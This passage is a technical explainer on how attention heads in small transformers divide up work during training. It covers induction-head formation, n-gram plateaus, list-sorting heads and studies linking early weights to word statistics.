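|---|---|---|---|
| First | $A_1-4A_2$ | $4A_2$ | $A_1$ |
| Second | 0 | $A_2$ | $A_2$ |

The model already gets both patterns exactly right, although head 3 is only a fifth of the way through its move. Any other split of its attention between the two positions would work equally well if all three OV matrices adjusted to match.

The head finishes moving because it also puts a little attention on irrelevant positions. This adds noise in proportion to the size of its OV matrix, which can shrink from $5A_2$ to $A_2$ if the head attends fully to the second position. The pressure to move disappears as the noise does, so the last part of the move can take a long time.

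Yüksel and colleagues proved that the head's attention ends up entirely on the second position, but only in a further simplified system where the other heads adjust immediately. The proof assumes that, at the start, the head favours the second pattern over the weaker ones and has some attention on other positions, and that the loss is already below the first plateau. It also assumes that the head never returns to the first position. The same argument works for later heads if the earlier ones have fully settled.

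No theorem covers a whole training run, from random weights to the final division of patterns among the heads. The results that connect real heads to the idealised ones hold only for a limited time in each phase. But the authors give an approximate argument that training reaches the required starting conditions from a wider range of weights. In a simulation of the unsimplified equations, the idealised curves for the later stages also closely matched the simulated ones.

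The simplified transformer also showed the predicted compensation on the original task. While one head was taking over group 2, the other two developed OV matrices that pointed against $A_2$. When another head later moved to group 3, the OV matrix of the head left on group 1 came to point against $A_3$. These negative weights support the theory more strongly than the staged loss curve does, because fewer theories would predict them. Someone who examined only one of the remaining heads during the first change could easily conclude that its purpose was to oppose group 2.

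### Shorter n-grams as stopping points

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, by Aditya Varre, Gizem Yüce and Nicolas Flammarion, describes a similar sequence in the first layer of a two-layer model. Each 32-token prompt has its own random rule for how a token depends on the two before it, so the model must estimate the statistics from the prompt. Two first-layer heads collect preceding tokens. A second-layer head then attends to earlier positions with the same history and averages the tokens that followed.

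Between the opening plateau and the full solution, the model reached a second plateau, where both first-layer heads attended to the previous token. There, the model made its predictions from the last token alone, like a bigram model whose counts come from the prompt. Attention-only transformers without the paper's simplifications went through the same sequence.

Solutions based on shorter n-grams are provably near-stationary points, where the gradient approaches zero as the prompts get longer and the attention scores get larger. The gradient is the average over prompts of the prediction error multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to the weights. At the bigram solution, this sensitivity depends only on the prompt's rule and its last token. Among prompts with the same rule that end in "the", the model predicts too high a probability for "spoon" after some and too low a probability after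 others, depending on the word before "the". Because the sensitivity is the same for all these prompts, the errors cancel and the gradient doesn't push the weights toward using the earlier word.

The same holds if every first-layer head attends to the previous token, as both did in the experiment. A vanishing gradient explains why training slows down once it reaches this state, but not why it gets there or how long it stays. The paper leaves those questions to future work.

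The likely reason is that the previous token is easier to use. It is not more important, because the two preceding tokens are equally informative in this task. To match on the previous token, the second layer compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, which takes one attention pattern in the first layer. Matching only on the token two places back takes two patterns, because the model must also fetch the token before the current one.

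### Heads that divide a range of numbers

The heads in the models so far divided up positions, whereas *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies heads that divide up tokens. The paper's one-layer attention-only model had two heads. It received ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order, followed by a separator, and had to write them out in ascending order.

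In the trained model, the QK matrices make each number attend most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself, and the OV matrices mostly copy the attended number. If the unsorted list contains 8, 3 and 5 and the model has just written 3, it attends more to 5 than to 8 and writes 5. These are copying skip trigrams, and the relative attention to each source token determines which number comes next.

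Both heads learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, when they still copied overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers into separate blocks, each handled by one head, and the loss fell further. The local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, also fell, which means that more of the nearby weight settings worked almost equally well. When trained without weight decay, the heads still divided the numbers, but less cleanly.

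Training on lists whose numbers were closer together produced a different division. The heads began to split the numbers between them, but one head's share shrank to nothing. That head then began to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to, opposing the other head across the whole range. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression, after a similar head in GPT-2. When they replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same but the loss rose slightly. The head had been increasing the model's confidence in correct predictions, whereas the GPT-2 head seems to reduce overconfidence.

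They traced the outcome to the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. In one set of experiments, they fixed the smallest gap at 2 and varied the largest one:

| Largest gap allowed | Variance of the gaps | Final roles of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One sorts, the other is almost switched off |
| 12 to 19 | 7.6 to 10.5 | One copies, the other suppresses |
| 21 to 27 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Each copies its own blocks of numbers |

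The average gap was between 4 and 5.2 throughout. The thresholds are not general, because in another set of lists, with an average gap of 2.7, a variance of 3.9 was enough for the heads to split the numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals suspect that weight decay shrinks a head when the data are too simple to need it, but they did not test this directly by varying the weight decay.

### From positions to skip trigrams

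In all three studies, the heads overlapped at first and took different roles later, but not always for the same reason. The tasks with groups of positions and with n-grams need several attention patterns, so the model cannot finish learning them while its heads all do the same thing. In the sorting task, one head can do almost all the sorting, and the division between heads depended on the data.

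Positional patterns also differ from skip trigrams in how often they occur. Every prompt in the task with three groups contains all three, so only their strength can decide the order. A skip trigram contributes only when its tokens are present, so its frequency also matters.

Skip trigrams are also less likely to need separate heads. One head can store both "soup … the, then spoon" and "ink … a, then pen" because they use different entries in both tables. Conflicting pairs like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are the exception.

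For such a pair, the softmax affects whether heads specialise at all. Take two heads with linear attention and merged weights, and start them small and almost identical. Let the two phrases be equally common, with a target of 2 for "mind" after "keep … in", 1 for "bay" after "keep … at", and 0 for the wrong combinations. Both heads first learn "keep in mind", each supplying half of the effect. They then separate, but each one ends up with a share of both phrases:

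| Pattern | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in, then mind | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| keep … in, then bay | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| keep … at, then mind | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| keep … at, then bay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unwanted skip trigrams cancel because head 2 gives "keep" a negative score when the destination is "at", which softmax attention cannot do. With linear attention, many such mixtures work equally well, and training does not push them toward one phrase per head.

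Anthropic's toy models showed that softmax does not guarantee a clean division either, though there is some pressure towards specialisation. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses several softmax heads in a version of single-location recall and points out that redundant or poorly specialised heads can keep adding noise to the output.

The mixture in the table also depends on merging the key and query weights. Linear heads that keep these weights separate can specialise, as in the regression task of Zhang and colleagues.

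## How do two-layer circuits form?

Two-layer circuits usually form late and abruptly, because each part helps little until the others have started to form. Solutions with fewer parts tend to form first. In one well-studied model, the two-layer circuit later fades and skip trigrams replace it.

### What a second layer adds

In a one-layer model, every head reads the embeddings, but a head in the second layer of a two-layer model also reads what the first-layer heads have added to the residual stream. Multiplying a first-layer head's output weights by a second-layer head's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which act like a direct connection between the two heads.

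A head has separate input weights for queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, called Q-, K- and V-composition. Suppose the first layer has one head. The vector at source position $j$ is then

$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\,W^{(1)}_{OV}W_E\,t_k$$

where the bracketed numbers refer to layers. Putting this into the score of a second-layer head produces several terms, including

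$$t_i^T\,\big(W_E^T\,W^{(2)}_{QK}\,W^{(1)}_{OV}W_E\big)\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\,t_k$$

In K-composition, the second head's score for position $j$ depends on the tokens that the first head attended to from $j$, whereas in a one-layer model the score can depend only on the tokens and positions at $i$ and $j$. In V-composition, the first head moves information from $k$ to $j$, and the second head then moves it from $j$ to $i$.

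### An induction head, step by step

Take a start marker followed by "dog 7 fox 1 dog". The next token should be "7", because "7" followed "dog" the first time. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) divides the computation into four operations:

1. At each position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It writes that token into a "buffer", a set of dimensions separate from those that hold the current token.
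3. In the second layer, the final "dog" attends to the position whose buffer contains "dog".
4. The second head copies the token at that position to the output.

| Token | In the buffer after layer 1 | Does it match the final "dog"? |
|---|---|---|
| dog | start marker | No |
| 7 | dog | Yes |
| fox | 7 | No |
| 1 | fox | No |
| dog | 1 | No |

The matching step uses K-composition because the keys come from the buffer. The circuit doesn't store a link between "dog" and "7", so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in training.

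Without position information, a one-layer model cannot predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The correct next token is "7" for the prompt "dog 7 fox 1 dog" and "1" for "fox 7 dog 1 dog". But the model must give the same output for both, because they contain the same tokens and end with the same one.

If the pairs always occupy the same positions, one layer can solve the task with the kind of competition Shlegeris used. One head copies the label of the first pair unless the second item matches the final token and draws attention away. Another head does the reverse. This method needs one head per pair, so it is impractical for long prompts, and it fails when the positions vary freely.

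### Early accounts with parts of the model fixed

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer model. They froze many of its matrices at their random starting values and treated the trained ones as associative memories. Such a memory is a sum of outer products,

$$W=\sum_i v_i u_i^T$$

If the vectors $u_i$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are, then $Wu_i\approx v_i$, so the matrix $W$ works like a list of stored pairs $(u_i, v_i)$. For example, it can link each position to the one before it in the first layer of an induction head. *How Transformers Get Rich* notes that the model always learned bigrams before the induction head.

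Reddy tried to explain why the last step is so abrupt. In the standard version of the task, each prompt contained eight labeled items followed by a new item to label. There were 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that predicted the label.

Accuracy on unfamiliar items rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned only to guess among the labels in the prompt, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The attention patterns of an induction head appeared at the jump. Reddy reproduced the jump in a simpler model that reduced the two attention layers to two numbers, one for attending to the previous token and one for matching the target to the buffers. This model depended on the training data in the same way as the full network.

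For a mathematical explanation, Reddy reduced the classifier to a single number too. Let $b$ be the extra score for the previous token in the first layer, $m$ the strength of matching in the second, and $c$ how well the classifier reads the label it receives. With $N$ pairs in the prompt and $K$ possible labels, the second-layer score of the right label is

$$y = m\,\frac{e^b}{e^b+N}$$

and the loss is

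$$L=\ln\!\Big(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(K-N)\,e^{-z'}\Big),\qquad z=c\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N},\quad z'=c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its lead over labels not in the prompt. The formulas for both leads contain $y$, and the formula for $y$ contains $b$.

Learning starts at the output end, as it did for a single softmax head. When $c$, $m$ and $b$ all start at zero, only $c$ has a gradient, of size $(K-N)/(K(2N+1))$. For 8 pairs and 32 labels, $c$ alone can lower the loss from 3.47 to 2.08, the value for guessing among the labels in the prompt. As $c$ grows, so does the gradient for $m$, and $b$ has a gradient once both $c$ and $m$ have grown. Matching and previous-token attention then develop quickly.

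If every possible label is in the prompt, $K=N$ and the gradient for $c$ vanishes too, so the model starts at a saddle. Reddy tested this in the two-parameter version. Only two of six runs learned to use the prompt properly, and the other four slowly approached a worse solution. Apparently, when some labels are missing from the prompt, the circuit starts to form because the model learns the easier skill of guessing among the labels that are present.

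*How Transformers Get Rich* calculates how long the delay lasts when a model has to learn an easy rule and an induction head together. The inputs are sequences of random numbers. One output must copy the number two places before the last, a simple 4-gram rule, and the other must match what an induction head would produce. The layers train one after the other. The first layer learns to attend only to the previous token, and then the second layer, which has one head for each rule, goes through four phases:

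| Phase | 4-gram rule | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Partial learning | At least 99% of its loss disappears | At least 99% of its loss remains |
| Plateau | Mostly learned | Hardly changes |
| Emergence | Mostly learned | Forms quickly |
| Convergence | Remaining error shrinks | Remaining error shrinks exponentially |

The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,T\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

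where $r$ is the weight of the 4-gram rule relative to the induction rule, $T$ is the length of the sequence, $\sigma$ is the starting size of the weights and $w$ sets how sharply the induction head must match. Doubling the length doubles the plateau, while reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 also doubles it.

The induction head forms later than the 4-gram head for two reasons. The 4-gram head learns where to attend through a single position parameter, while the induction head depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, which starts small and grows slowly. The induction rule also accounts for a much smaller share of the initial loss. But because the first layer finishes training before the second begins, the analysis cannot show how the two layers affect each other's learning.

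### Weights that training never leaves

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), by Tiberiu Musat, Tiago Pimentel, Nicolas Zucchet and Thomas Hofmann, lets the attention patterns in all layers train together. It covers a class of tasks the researchers call block-list tasks. A prompt is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model must complete the last one. In associative recall, each block is a pair such as "dog 7", and the last block is just "dog". In-context n-grams use longer blocks. Other tasks require following a chain, such as from "dog" to "7" in one block and from "7" to "tree" in another.

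The analysis relies on symmetries in the data. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, such as "salt" and "pepper". If we swap "salt" and "pepper" with "soup" and "spoon" throughout the data, every prompt remains as likely as before. The blocks also have random gaps between them, so only distances within a block carry information. Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence, which prevents the model from memorising them.

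Suppose the weights already treat all pairs alike. Swapping two pairs then changes neither the data nor the average gradient, so a step of gradient descent cannot introduce a difference between them. A QK table for these four tokens can have only three different values:

| | salt | pepper | soup | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **salt** | same | partner | other | other |
| **pepper** | partner | same | other | other |
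| **soup** | other | other | same | partner |
| **spoon** | other | other | partner | same |

The researchers centre the embeddings so that they sum to zero, which removes the "other" value. Two numbers then describe the whole table, however many tokens there are. A similar argument for positions leaves one number for each distance within a block.

Musat and colleagues prove that a model whose weights have this form keeps it throughout training. In mathematical terms, the set of such weights is an invariant manifold. They do not prove that the manifold is attractive, meaning that models that start elsewhere move towards it. Their only evidence for this is from experiments in which the weights lined up with the manifold during training.

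The proof also simplifies the model by merging the key and query weights, making all embeddings perpendicular, and fixing the OV matrices so that each head writes to its own dimensions. This leaves only the QK matrices and a final output matrix to train. Keeping everything separate doubles the required width with each extra layer of single-head attention. The result also holds only for the exact average gradient. The paper sketches an extension to trainable OV matrices but does not prove it.

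### What the coordinates mean

For a two-layer model with one head per layer and blocks of two tokens, the set has 28 dimensions. The first layer has four coordinates, which control attention to the same token, the partner token, the same position and the previous position. The second layer has 16, because its query and key can each use either the original embedding or the first head's output, and each of these four combinations allows the same four kinds of attention. The output matrix has eight, because for each of four routes through the model it can produce either the token carried by that route or that token's partner.

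In training, only four of the 28 coordinates grew appreciably:

| Coordinate | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | First-layer QK matrix | Attends to the previous position |
| $\beta$ | Second-layer QK matrix | Matches the current token to the token that the first head fetched |
| $\gamma$ | Output matrix | Outputs the token that the second head fetched |
| $\delta$ | Output matrix | Outputs the usual partner of the current token |

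The first three make up an induction head and allow in-context learning, which means using information from the prompt. The fourth is a set of memorised bigrams, a form of in-weights learning. The researchers deleted everything except certain coordinates to check these roles:

| Coordinates kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 77% | 22% |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 75% | 10% |
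| $\delta$ | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 5% at most | 6% at most |

On the in-weights test, $\delta$ alone scores 99%, so the full model's low score does not mean that it failed to memorise the pairs. The right answer is missing from the prompt in that test, so the induction head presumably copies something else and overrides $\delta$.

The researchers also trained a model in which they reset all but these four coordinates to zero after each step. It learned in much the same way as the unrestricted model. This is good evidence that the four coordinates capture the main dynamics of this run, though the run used one random seed and only 250 training steps.

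### How the data decide between memory and context

The model learned $\delta$ first, since this takes a single coordinate. The memorised pairs then answered some of the training examples, and those examples no longer gave the induction head a useful gradient. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of examples that end in a rare token, and $f_v$ the fraction of the remaining examples in which the prompt gives a common token an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

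$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If 10% of examples end in a rare token and the usual partner is always right for the rest, this is 0.1, and the induction head forms about ten times more slowly. If half of the common tokens have unusual partners instead, the fraction is 0.55. As with a single skip trigram, rarer means proportionally slower, but what counts here is how often memory fails.

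The result is exact only for a very large vocabulary and fully memorised pairs. It also assumes that the final token's usual partner does not appear in an unrelated block. The main experiment barely tests the formula, because 90% of its tokens were rare and the predicted reduction was only 10%.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant block occurs $b$ times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient for the induction circuit is $b$ times as large as when it occurs once. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar benefit from repetition for a single attention pattern.

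Reddy's experiments found effects in the same direction. Repeating a class within the prompt, adding more classes and making each class more varied all increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in ordinary text, the network learned to do both, memorising the common classes and using the prompt for the rest.

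### Three possible induction heads in one model

A three-layer model with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues studied how the initial weights affect which one forms. They used only rare tokens, so that the model could not rely on memory, and trained only the seven coordinates that the three circuits use. Across several thousand trials, they varied the starting strength of two matching coordinates and started the others at zero.

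The simplest guess is that a circuit wins if its own parts start out strong, but this was only partly true:

| Circuit | Starting weights that favour it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Strong matching between layers 2 and 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Strong matching between layers 1 and 2, which is not part of this circuit |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong matching between layers 1 and 2, and also between layers 2 and 3 |

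The circuits interact because they share layers. Both circuits that include layer 1 rely on it to attend to the previous token, so anything that strengthens this behaviour can help them both. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 instead relies on layer 2 to attend to the previous token, which conflicts with the circuit in layers 1 and 2, where layer 2 does the matching. The researchers suggest that strong matching between layers 2 and 3 indirectly helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by encouraging the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

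The boundaries between initial weights that led to different winning circuits were sharp where the circuits competed and blurred where they cooperated. A small difference in initial weights can therefore determine which layers perform the task, even when the task and data are the same. However, the experiment varied only two of the seven coordinates, and it is unclear whether the same boundaries would appear with ordinary random weights.

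### An induction head that gives way to skip trigrams

In the models described so far, the induction head stayed once it had formed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case where it did not. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images, followed by a third image to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, though usually in a different drawing. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either get the label from the prompt or memorise it.

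Four tests with altered prompts distinguished the possible strategies:

| Test | Change to the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels become 0 and 1 | Whether the model can use the pairs in the prompt |
| In-weights | Neither the character nor its label appears | Whether the model can answer purely from memory |
| Mixed | The right label appears, but the matching character does not | Whether the model can use memory to choose between the labels in the prompt |
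| Flip | The two characters exchange labels | Which strategy dominates: accuracy is 100% for in-context learning and 0% for the mixed strategy |

In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while. It then coexisted with the mixed strategy from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, gradually giving way to it. By the end, the model scored 98.7% on the mixed test and 0% on the flip test. It scored 0.08% on the in-weights test, so it almost never answered from memory alone.

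The mixed strategy consists of copying skip trigrams of the form "label … image, then label". At the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the final image to its training label, even if that label now stood next to a different character. When the researchers set a head's attention by hand, its output followed the label it attended to. The eight heads shared 12,800 such patterns, possibly in superposition.

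A one-layer model trained on the same data learned this strategy just as well and never developed in-context learning. Yet the two-layer model depended on its first layer. Removing the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys reduced accuracy on the mixed test to 57.5%, and removing its influence on the values reduced it to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing its influence on the queries left accuracy at 95.4%.

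### How the two strategies share a layer

Both strategies used the same second layer but differed in the first. During in-context learning, first-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it. As the mixed strategy took over, they switched to attending from each label to itself. The researchers believe that these heads then turned the label into a typical image of its character, which the second layer could match to the final image as before. They could not verify this directly.

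Singh and colleagues had stronger evidence that the change happened in the first layer. They took models from different points in training and replaced each model's second layer with the one from the end of training. After the opening plateau, these combined models behaved almost exactly like the originals, including during the in-context phase. When the researchers froze the first layer at some point, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

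The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but cooperate through the second. To test for cooperation, the researchers reassigned the labels at random in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. A new model improved little for a long time, while a model given the second layer from the end of normal training learned quickly. In-context learning thus emerged more easily when another strategy could also solve the task.

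That second layer might have kept some trace of an earlier induction head. To rule this out, the researchers trained a model on data that permitted only the mixed strategy and reused its second layer. This layer helped in-context learning form if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. A half-formed mixed strategy apparently provides a useful second layer, which becomes too specialised with more training.

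Competition between in-context learning and the mixed strategy was just as clear. When the researchers switched a model with a fully formed mixed strategy to the normal data, in-context learning never appeared. In-context learning is also not a necessary step toward the mixed strategy, which developed in much the same way without it when they prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token.

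The analysis of Musat and colleagues fixes the OV matrices, so it leaves out the learning that this sharing requires. To translate labels into characters, the first layer must learn the translation in its OV matrix. A model with fixed OV matrices could build a similar skip-trigram circuit only by learning the association elsewhere, such as in the second layer's QK matrix. The two strategies could then no longer share the second layer unchanged.

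### Making the induction head last

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a model with four vectors. Let $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared parts in the second layer, $a$ for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and $d$ for its role in the mixed strategy. A star marks the target value, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The loss is

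$$\Big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\Big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\kappa\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The first two factors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task. When $\mu$ is positive, the in-context strategy alone never brings the loss to zero. The last term adds a penalty when the first layer serves both roles at once. The mixed strategy is slower to learn because the vector $d$ has 160 entries, while the others have 20.

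In most simulations with $\mu=0.1$, the in-context strategy formed first and then disappeared, as it did in the transformer. The simulations also reproduced a brief setback in the mixed strategy just as the in-context one was forming. With $\mu=0$, the faster in-context strategy remained.

This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning in the real model. In-context learning had to match two different drawings of a character, whereas the mixed strategy matched a drawing to a fixed label. The researchers removed this disadvantage by using the same image for both drawings. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, though it fades much more slowly in such a model anyway. This result supports the four-vector model more strongly than the model's resemblance to the original curves does, because the researchers chose the experiment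 before seeing the result.

The pattern depends on the data and the model's architecture. With 1,600 characters and only five drawings of each, in-context learning never emerged, probably because the mixed strategy formed too quickly. Two-layer models with rotary or fixed sinusoidal position encodings also failed to develop it. In one setting with MLPs, in-context learning disappeared and later came back.

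Reddy saw no such disappearance and suggested that larger networks trained on finite data might slowly memorise the answers. Singh and colleagues' result shows that the disappearance does not require a large network, but their training set was finite, while Reddy's network received items with fresh random variation. There was a further reason for the induction head to persist in Musat and colleagues' model, since memorising pairs could never solve the examples with rare tokens.

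## Do the results hold for models trained on real text?

Some of the results hold. As the toy models predict, attention-only models trained on text first learn bigrams, then which earlier words make a word more likely, and then where to attend. There is less evidence about individual skip trigrams, because most studies of text models follow whole heads or broad types of token.

### Predicting early weights from word counts

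In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated a model's early weights directly from statistics of its training text. Their model keeps softmax, residual connections and learned scores for distance, and all its layers train together on next-token prediction. It has no feed-forward layers and only one head per layer, with merged query and key weights. Each token has its own dimension in the residual stream.

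All the weights start at or near zero, so at first only the output matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, has a useful gradient. The value matrix's gradient contains the output matrix as a factor, and the QK matrix's gradient contains both. Let $t=s\eta$ be the number of steps times the learning rate. The output matrix grows as $t$. The value matrix then grows at a rate proportional to $t$, which adds up to $t^2/2$. The QK matrix grows at a rate proportional to $t\times t^2/2$, which adds up to $t^4/8$. With separate steps, the formulas are slightly different:

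| Weights | Size after $s$ steps | For many small steps | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $s\eta$ | $t$ | $B$ |
| Value | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2$ | $t^2/2$ | $\Phi^TB^T$ |
| QK | $\left[3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right]\eta^4$ | $t^4/8$ | $Q$ |

At $t=0.02$, the three multipliers are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. The OV table is the product of the value and output matrices, so it grows as $t^3/2$, still faster than the QK table. The one-pattern softmax model had the same order.

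The letters in the last column stand for statistics of the text. $B$ records bigrams. If $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $n$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$B_{ij}=P(i)\left(P(j\mid i)-\frac1n\right)$$

In the researchers' training text, the entries for "red" are large for "ball", "dress" and "truck".

The product $\Sigma=B^TB$ measures interchangeability. Two tokens score highly if they tend to follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad" do, and common tokens count for more. $\Phi$ measures context, which is how often one token occurs anywhere before another, compared with a baseline. For "fish", the high-scoring context words include "pond", "lake" and "boat".

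Together, these statistics describe an early, blurred form of a skip trigram. The OV table is proportional to $\Phi^T\Sigma$, so attending to "pond" raises the logits of "fish" and of words that tend to follow the same words as "fish". While attention is uniform, this happens whatever the current token is, as in Rosenfeld's trigger models.

The dependence on the current token comes from $Q$. For each prediction in the training text, one calculates how strongly the OV table links each earlier token to the token that actually came next, subtracts the average over all the earlier tokens, and assigns the result to the pair of current and earlier tokens. The score for "the" attending to "pond" therefore rises if "pond" usually predicts what follows "the" better than the other earlier words do. The softmax equations for a single head contained the same comparison with an average.

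The formulas are the same for every layer, and none of them depends on one layer using another's output. An induction head can therefore only come from the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

### How far the approximation reaches

Im and colleagues proved error bounds for texts of length $T$ and models with $L$ layers, as long as

$$s \le \frac1\eta\,\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right)$$

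Their main experiment used three layers, texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. With these values, the proof covers only five steps. Even for those steps, the error it allows in the QK matrix is larger than the predicted matrix, so the evidence for the QK formula comes from the experiment.

The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models, restricted to the 3,000 most common words. The researchers trained the model for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, and compared its weights with the formulas using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity never fell below 0.998 for any matrix. A version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word fragments gave nearly the same result over ten passes.

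At a learning rate ten times as high, the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35. All the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. The formulas therefore describe the weights for far longer than the proof guarantees.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of a matrix, so these comparisons test what the weights contain but not how fast they grow. Another experiment gives some indirect evidence about size. The researchers took the model trained at the higher rate and removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time:

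| Component removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| QK matrix, in each of the three layers | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix, in each of the three layers | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

One would expect this order if the output matrix had grown most and the QK matrices least. But the predicted part of the attention scores hardly affected the loss. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about bigrams and triggers, but much weaker evidence about complete skip trigrams.

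The researchers also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with feed-forward layers, several heads per layer and separate query and key weights. Its weights are not tables of tokens, so the researchers compared which tokens the model and the formulas treated as similar. Early in training, agreement was very strong in every layer, except for attention in the first. It then gradually weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Individual heads began to differ soonest in a middle layer. This test is looser than the one on TinyStories because different sets of weights can produce similar relationships between tokens.

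### Which heads memorise?

The most detailed history of an attention-only model trained on ordinary text is of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. Researchers at Timaeus trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. It learned bigrams in the first 900 steps, then n-grams and skip n-grams. Previous-token heads formed by about step 8,500 and induction heads by about step 17,500. Until the previous-token heads formed, the model behaved first like a zero-layer model and then like a one-layer model.

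*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* measures how complex each head became. Consider all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of it. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\text{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

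For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the coefficient is ½. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient, so a higher value means more weights have to be set precisely. The "refined" version varies the weights of one head while holding the rest of the model fixed, and can also measure the loss on a different kind of text.

The researchers estimate $\lambda$ by randomly perturbing the weights and averaging the rise in loss. This method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

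The heads started with similar coefficients and then diverged. Clustering the curves automatically gave the same groups as separately classifying the heads by what they did. In the second layer, the two induction heads had low coefficients, while the heads that memorised the most n-grams and skip n-grams had the highest. This makes sense, because an induction head applies one rule to every token, whereas a memorising head needs weights for many separate associations.

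Eleven of the 16 heads belonged to the memorising group. This group is partly a leftover category, since it contains every head that was not a previous-token, current-token or induction head. Disabling these heads mainly damaged predictions of n-grams and skip n-grams, but many of those patterns consisted of adjacent tokens. The coefficient does not measure how much of a head's complexity comes from skip trigrams in particular.

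The refined coefficient also suggested a difference between the two induction heads that the researchers could test. The heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. When the researchers disabled that head, the model's predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters, as expected.

### First-layer heads that change jobs

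One head can store a skip trigram, but a longer pattern may need heads in both layers. To track the simpler patterns, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* measures the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer. This text contains only patterns that a one-layer model can predict. The first-layer memorising heads began to lose information about these patterns at about the time previous-token heads formed.

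One of these heads handled miscellaneous patterns at step 8,500. By the end of training, disabling it mostly affected closing brackets, which a second-layer head also specialised in. The researchers disrupted only the connection from the first-layer memorising heads to that second-layer head. This worsened predictions of nested brackets from about the time the first-layer heads seemed to change roles, but had little effect on non-nested brackets by the end of training.

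In a model trained on text, some simple patterns move from the first layer to the second, and the first-layer heads take on a supporting role. You could not see this from the finished weights alone. The image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues also reused its layers, but skip trigrams eventually replaced its induction head, whereas the induction heads in the Pile model remained for at least 50,000 steps.

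### Watching types of token separate

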